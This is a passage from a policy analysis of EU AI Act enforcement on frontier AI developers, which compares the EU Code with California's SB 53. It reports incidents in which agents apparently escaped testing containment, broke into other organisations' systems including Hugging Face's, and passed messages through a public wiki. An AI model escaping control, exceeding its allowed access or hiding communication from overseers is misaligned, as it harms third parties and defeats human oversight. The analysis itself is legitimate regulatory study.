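A Commission official, speaking anonymously in the same report, agreed that the AI Office would not police the testing phase. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

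The comparison makes sense as policy, because the exclusion exists to protect research, and an agent inside another company's servers is no longer just a research matter. It fits the text less well. The duties for models depend on whether a provider has made a model available on the EU market, and losing control of a model is not the same as supplying it to customers. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which might help the Commission, but the companies could reply that they had planned closed tests and never chose to run a real-world one.

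The Commission would be on safer legal ground if it relied on the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell in Europe. Under Article 91 it can ask for any information it needs to assess whether a provider complies. It could ask about a containment failure in testing because a company that can't contain one model may also be assessing its other models badly. If the company later releases the tested model in the EU, it must assess that model's risks too, and would struggle to justify ignoring what happened during the tests. Neither argument requires the Act to cover the test itself. But both support a request for information better than a fine for the escape, and they don't help with a model that the company never releases in Europe.

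OpenAI has also reported an incident to the Commission. According to KIberblick, the company confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz to exchange messages, and the Commission confirmed two days later that it had received a report from OpenAI. A company may file as a precaution, so OpenAI hasn't necessarily accepted the Commission's view of the law. The timing could become an issue because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks before the company confirmed the incident publicly. The Commission would not say when it received the report.

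### Models that only the developer uses

Developers also use models internally after testing them, for example to write code or research the next model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that Article 2(8) does not exclude this internal use. On its reading, the exclusion covers work before any deployment, such as planning, pre-training and later improvements. Once a company starts using a system, the Act can apply even if no customer has access, and it can also apply when people use the system's output in the EU.

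The Commission's guidance gives this reading some support, because its exception for models that a provider uses only for internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Signatories of the Code have also agreed not to use a model internally until they have judged its risks acceptable. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act to conduct that the Act excludes.

Article 2(6) is a further obstacle because it exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A developer might claim this exemption for a model that helps design its successor, although the claim is difficult if the company plans to sell the result, because research must be the sole purpose. Geography is another obstacle. If staff in San Francisco use one model to improve another, and nothing the first model produces reaches Europe directly, the connection with the EU market is weak.

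The outcome matters for the Act's influence outside Europe. Bradford's theory explains why a company might adapt a product it wants to sell to Europeans, but under that theory the company has little reason to adapt a model it keeps to itself. If the Commission's broader view prevailed, EU law could reach risks in an American laboratory months before a European customer used the model. Under Scannell's view, a developer could keep its most dangerous work outside the law's scope by delaying release.

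### Forty safety staff and the companies' own word

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the expertise to enforce the rules. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

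Christoph considers the Office badly under-resourced. He cites a recommendation by the campaign group Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The safety unit has about a quarter of that number, though the comparison is rough because other units also deal with these models, for example on copyright.

The July 2026 amendments also add to the AI Office's workload by putting it in charge of many finished AI products, including those built into the largest online platforms and those whose maker also developed the underlying model. In October, the Commission published a separate set of draft procedural rules for these products (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

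Outside experts can partly make up for the shortage. The European Commission has recruited a Scientific Panel of 60 specialists, most of them academics, who serve in a personal capacity for two years. The panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation, and it can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself. Euronews reported that the experts worried about inadequate security at leading developers and about unreported incidents.

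Finding people to evaluate a frontier model is harder. When the Commission chooses an independent expert, it must consider any contract the expert has had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. This guards against conflicts of interest, but developers already pay many of the best-qualified testers. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

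With so few people, the AI Office has to rely heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and two other organisations warn that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, is too close to the systemic-risk threshold for outsiders to classify. The AI Office can ask DeepSeek for the exact compute figure and fine it for a false answer, but checking the answer would require training records that are probably in China.

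Pressure from Washington may also make the Commission cautious. In August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies, and most of the providers that the AI Office would have to confront are American. The first requests still went out, and there is no known evidence that trade threats stopped or delayed any of them, although a decision not to open a case would leave little trace. The pressure may also be easing. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU revived its push for a global AI agreement in November, after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. Such demands from an American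 regulator make it harder to portray the EU's questions as an attack on American business.

### What the threat of a recall is worth

On 11 September 2026 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told journalists that developers should get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to KIberblick, the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

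For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, a recall would mean cutting off European customers. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June showed how quickly a model can become unavailable. But the developer of an open-weight model can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

A recall would also hurt Europeans. Companies that had built products on the model would have to switch suppliers at short notice, while competitors in other countries could keep using the model. The Commission would therefore probably hesitate to withdraw a leading model unless the danger were obvious, and developers know this. A threat to withdraw a minor product, or a single function such as an agent's ability to act on the open internet, is more believable.

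Even a successful recall would directly change only what Europeans can use, and the developer could keep selling the same model in Japan and Brazil. The threat of a recall could have a wider effect if it persuaded a developer to accept binding commitments instead. For example, a developer that promised to run its tests on computers with no internet connection would have to make that change wherever the tests take place, which for most leading developers is the United States. By December 2026 the Commission had not announced any such commitments.

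### Whether any request changed conduct outside Europe

No developer is publicly known to have changed its conduct outside Europe because of a request from the AI Office. Such a change would be hard to detect because the Commission has published neither the requests nor a full list of the companies that received them, and it must protect business secrets in the replies. A company that tightened its security after a request would also have little reason to disclose why.

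Training-data summaries are the best candidates for a worldwide effect of the AI Office's enforcement powers. The AI Accountability Lab had found roughly twice as many by early December as by early August, and between those dates the Commission wrote to developers without one. If its requests prompted any of the summaries found later, such as those from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, people everywhere can now read them as a result. But some may already have been online, and a new summary doesn't show that a developer changed its training data.

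Changes to how developers contain their models would matter more. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they had done differently after the incidents. Any improvements they reported would apply in the laboratories where they build models for every market. But the companies had strong reasons to act before those questions arrived. The incidents had embarrassed them, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating, and a non-profit had sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach, a case that OpenAI calls meritless. A change that a company made between the summer and November can't be a response to the November questions, though it might be to earlier talks with the AI Office.

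## Separating the effect of EU rules from other pressures

Between July 2025 and August 2026, frontier developers had to respond to the EU's Code, a new Californian law, a New York law, American plans for federal testing, and security incidents of their own. Many of these rules call for similar conduct. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international frameworks for frontier AI and identifies four shared elements: a written safety framework, its publication, an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and measures against catastrophic outcomes. A developer that does all four could be complying with any of these frameworks. The EU's influence is therefore easiest to see where its rules differ from the others.

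### The other pressures and their dates

The oldest pressures are voluntary codes and commitments. The G7 countries published a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Twelve companies had published such policies by March 2025, four months before the EU's Code came out, so the Code can't be the reason they began publishing them.

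California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the strongest rival explanation because it is binding and covers most of the same companies. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), after lawmakers replaced much of its text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). They also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). New York still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

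The US federal government has pushed both to limit AI regulation and to test advanced models. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By mid-2026, however, his administration was preparing a federal framework for testing advanced models, which it aimed to have in place by early August, according to OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers at the same time, so a developer that expanded its cyber tests that summer could have been preparing for the federal framework or for EU enforcement.

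Customers can also demand safety documents before they buy. *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* (Willing, 2026) describes AI regulation as a growing purchasing issue for customer-service teams. But if customers ask because of the new laws, their demands are partly an effect of those laws. Insurers could make similar demands, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions insurers when explaining its legal framework.

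Incidents can quickly change a company's position on regulation. OpenAI opposed California's first frontier AI bill in 2024 and did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company asked California to add rules to SB 53 in August 2026, after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. EU enforcement began the same month, but the incidents explain the request better.

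### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must:

- publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year
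- publish any material change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days
- publish a report with each new model, summarising the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators
- send a state agency summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger

A system card can serve as the report on a new model. The law also protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

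SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and outside testing. But the law "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (11 September 2025). A developer could therefore comply by writing that it uses outside evaluators only occasionally, which would fall short of the Code. The Code requires developers to disclose more to the regulator, but less to the public, than SB 53 does.

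SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, far below the 3% of worldwide turnover that the AI Act allows. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. The group is campaigning for stronger rules, but SB 53 does lack any equivalent of the AI Office's powers to demand documents and evaluate models itself.

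SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" has two parts. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
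- evade the control of its developer or user

Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write software that shuts down hospital computers and causes $2 billion in damage. The damage is large enough to meet the definition, but the attack probably falls outside it because humans directed the attack. The same attack would count if the model had carried it out alone. The Code covers both cases because its definition of cyber offence includes making attacks easier for humans.

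SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation. The committee's analysis warns about persuasive chatbots and fake political content, but lawmakers left these out of the definition.

### Four tests and their weaknesses

If a practice changed after a key date for the EU rules but before any similar rule existed elsewhere, the EU rules are the more likely cause. However, companies prepare for laws months in advance and may not disclose new practices until long after adopting them. Timing also helps little when several pressures coincide, as they did in August 2026.

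If a company's framework uses wording that appears in only one law, that shows that its drafters consulted that law. This test becomes less reliable as legislators copy one another, as New York copied California. Companies also influence the laws they later quote. And a lawyer can copy a definition into a framework without changing what the engineers do.

Comparing companies that signed the Code with Meta, which didn't, helps to rule out California's SB 53 as the explanation, because that law almost certainly binds Meta too. But companies chose whether to sign, so they may have differed beforehand. There are also very few of them, and xAI doesn't fit the pattern because it signed the safety chapter but isn't among the signatories known to have added the risk of manipulation to a framework. The comparison also measures only the effect of the Code, because the AI Act binds Meta as well.

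One way to isolate the effect of EU rules is to compare what a company does in Europe with what it does elsewhere. If it does something only for Europe, EU law is almost certainly the reason. OpenAI's Irish board, for example, oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". If a company does the same thing everywhere, the comparison can't show whether an EU rule spread or the company would have followed the practice anyway. The comparison is therefore most reliable for Europe-only practices, which are the least relevant to whether EU rules have worldwide influence.

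### The timing of three frameworks

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The EU duties begin |
| 22 September 2025 | Google adds harmful manipulation to its framework |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic announces its Frontier Compliance Framework |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework |
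| 23 July 2026 | Anthropic's website lists harmful manipulation among the risks its framework covers |
| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement begins |

The clearest case is Google, which added manipulation to the risks it covers ten weeks after the Code made the subject compulsory for signatories and a week before California's SB 53 became law. Even if Google had prepared early for SB 53, the bill gave it no reason to address manipulation.

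Anthropic announced its framework in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), 13 days before that law, SB 53, took effect and more than four months after the EU duties began. The timing and title make SB 53 the likelier reason Anthropic published the framework, but the law can't explain why the framework covers manipulation.

Anthropic had also proposed a federal transparency law in 2025, naming weapons and misaligned AI acting autonomously as the risks. Neither that list nor the company's voluntary policy includes manipulation, so the Code is the most likely reason the legal framework does.

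The timing of OpenAI's framework is inconclusive. OpenAI published it 147 days after California's SB 53 took effect and 66 days before EU enforcement began, which fits a response to EU enforcement better than a response to SB 53. But OpenAI already had duties under both laws, and the framework may have taken a long time to write.

### OpenAI's framework beside the two legal texts

The wording of OpenAI's framework gives more evidence of its origins. The table compares the published framework with SB 53 and the Code's safety chapter.

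| Subject | OpenAI's framework | SB 53 | The Code | Closer match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | No figures | SB 53 |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Almost the same definition as OpenAI's | The Code |
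| Weapons | Enabling attacks or accidents | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Almost the same definition as OpenAI's | The Code |
| Harmful manipulation | "Strategic distortion of human behavior" | Not covered | "Strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" | The Code |
| Loss of control | Inability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model", and autonomous murder, assault, extortion or theft | The same list of crimes | The same phrase about control | Both |
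| Internal use | "In some cases", for risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms" | Internal risks, including from "circumventing oversight mechanisms" | All systemic risks | SB 53 |
| Tests between full assessments | "Lighter-touch model evaluations" at "trigger points" | Not covered | The same terms | The Code |
| Changes to the framework | A changelog, published within 30 days | Reasons, published within 30 days | A changelog | Both |

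The cyber definition almost certainly comes from *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, since it shares 32 consecutive words with the definition there. The weapons definition shares 30 consecutive words with its counterpart there. The terms for lighter tests also match those in the copy of the safety chapter published by Future of Life Institute.

OpenAI borrowed just as clearly from California's law, using its phrases "foreseeable and material" and "materially contribute" as well as its figures. OpenAI must have worked from a late version of the bill, because the July 2025 draft set the figure at 100 people and referred to "a serious or violent felony" without mentioning murder or assault. An earlier analysis by the same Assembly committee, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes that draft. New York's final law draws on the same Californian text, but OpenAI names only California's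 law.

OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines the two laws in a single sentence, which begins with the Code's phrase about directing, modifying or shutting down a model and ends with California's list of crimes.

OpenAI also left some things out. Its figure counts only deaths, while California's also counts serious injuries. An accident that killed 30 people and seriously injured 40 would pass California's threshold but not OpenAI's, although OpenAI's definition isn't limited to harms above that figure. On manipulation, the Code covers attempts to influence "high-stakes decision-makers", such as a finance minister, while OpenAI's examples are campaigns to sway the public, including influence operations and election interference.

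OpenAI's drafters evidently consulted both the European and Californian texts, but where the two differ in strength, OpenAI sometimes uses the European definition and makes only the weaker Californian commitment. For example, it makes the use of outside experts optional. That could satisfy California's law, which requires only a description of the company's approach, but not the EU Code.

### Whether the wording changed a test or a release

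A new definition matters to users only if it leads the developer to run another test, add a safeguard or hold back a model. Much of OpenAI's decision-making appears to have stayed the same. Its upper two risk tiers for cyber offence and for biological and chemical weapons closely follow the "High" and "Critical" thresholds in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, including the comparison with tools available in 2021. OpenAI wrote those thresholds before the Code was final and before SB 53 was law.

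The lower figure for severe harm may therefore have little practical effect. If OpenAI requires the same safeguards at each tier, the new definition adds no safeguards to a model that could help cause a smaller disaster.

OpenAI took its definition of manipulation from the Code, but its public framework has no tiers for that risk and doesn't specify what test result would stop a release. Google has set a threshold for manipulation, so it has more reason to test for it before a launch. No developer is publicly known to have delayed or changed a release because of such a test.

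There is strong public evidence that EU rules influenced the text of the frameworks, but only weak evidence that the rules influenced the decisions behind them. OpenAI's confidential filings could show a larger effect.

### Whether the EU influenced California's law

If California copied the EU, practices that seem to come from SB 53 would be partly European in origin. There is some evidence that it did. The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis says the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". SB 1047 was the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and the working group was a panel of experts he then convened. The group's report discusses the AI Act's compute threshold and praises the flexibility to change it.

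The working group's report and the Code also had a contributor in common. Bommasani, whom the committee's footnotes list as the report's first author, also helped write the Code's transparency chapter. The report came out on 17 June 2025 and the chapter on 10 July. Ideas could have passed between them in either direction.

But the provisions of SB 53 seem to come more from California than from the EU. Its threshold of 10^26 operations was already in SB 1047, as were safety protocols for the largest models. DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces key elements of the law to the working group. SB 53 also lacks the Code's most distinctive requirement, on manipulation. Lawmakers had planned to require independent audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement before the final vote, which moved the law further from the Code's emphasis on outside evaluation.

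OpenAI tried to connect the two systems more directly. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked California to treat developers that signed the Code as compliant with state law in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom dated 11 August. Lehane noted that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that the state was considering. California did not agree. SB 53 lets a state agency accept equivalent federal rules in place of its own, but only for reporting incidents.

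The letter helps explain OpenAI's later framework. The company wanted one set of rules for the EU and California, and when California didn't provide it, OpenAI wrote a single document that combined the two sets of rules.

The EU may have encouraged California to legislate, but there is little sign that it determined what SB 53 requires. Even if California had clearly copied the EU's rules, the effect would be de jure, because developers would be obeying Californian law.

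### How strongly the evidence points to the EU

The ratings below are judgements about what caused each practice, not about whether it has spread beyond Europe. "Strong" means that at least one of the four tests points clearly to the EU rules for general-purpose models and no other pressure explains the practice as well. "Moderate" means that the evidence favours the EU rules as the cause but another pressure is a plausible explanation. "Weak" means that another pressure explains the practice at least as well.

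| Practice | Evidence for EU influence | Main rival explanation | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing training-data summaries on the EU template | The format, and publication just before enforcement | AB 2013, for some of the content | Strong |
| Sending Model Reports to the AI Office | Only the EU requires them | None | Strong |
| Including harmful manipulation in safety frameworks | Google's timing, OpenAI's wording and the contrast with Meta | Developers copying one another | Strong |
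| Defining cyber and weapons risks as OpenAI now does | Long passages identical to the Code | None | Strong |
| Organising model documentation as DeepSeek did for V4 | Headings that match the EU form | Customers' need for technical information | Moderate |
| Publishing a safety framework at xAI | The first final version came 18 days after the duties began | The Seoul commitments | Moderate |
| Publishing a safety framework at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | The Code requires one | Earlier practice, the Seoul commitments and SB 53 | Weak |
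| Testing for manipulation before release | New definitions, and a threshold at Google | Developers' own research | Weak |
| Reporting misaligned behaviour more fully in system cards | The Code covers loss of control | Safety incidents and more capable models | Weak |
| Containing models better during tests | The AI Office's questions | The incidents themselves and American investigations | Weak |
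| Obeying robots.txt | The Code's copyright chapter | Practice older than the Code | Weak |
| Setting the threshold for severe harm at 50 deaths | None | SB 53 | None |
| Withholding models and features from Europe | None | Data protection law, the Digital Markets Act and American export controls | None |
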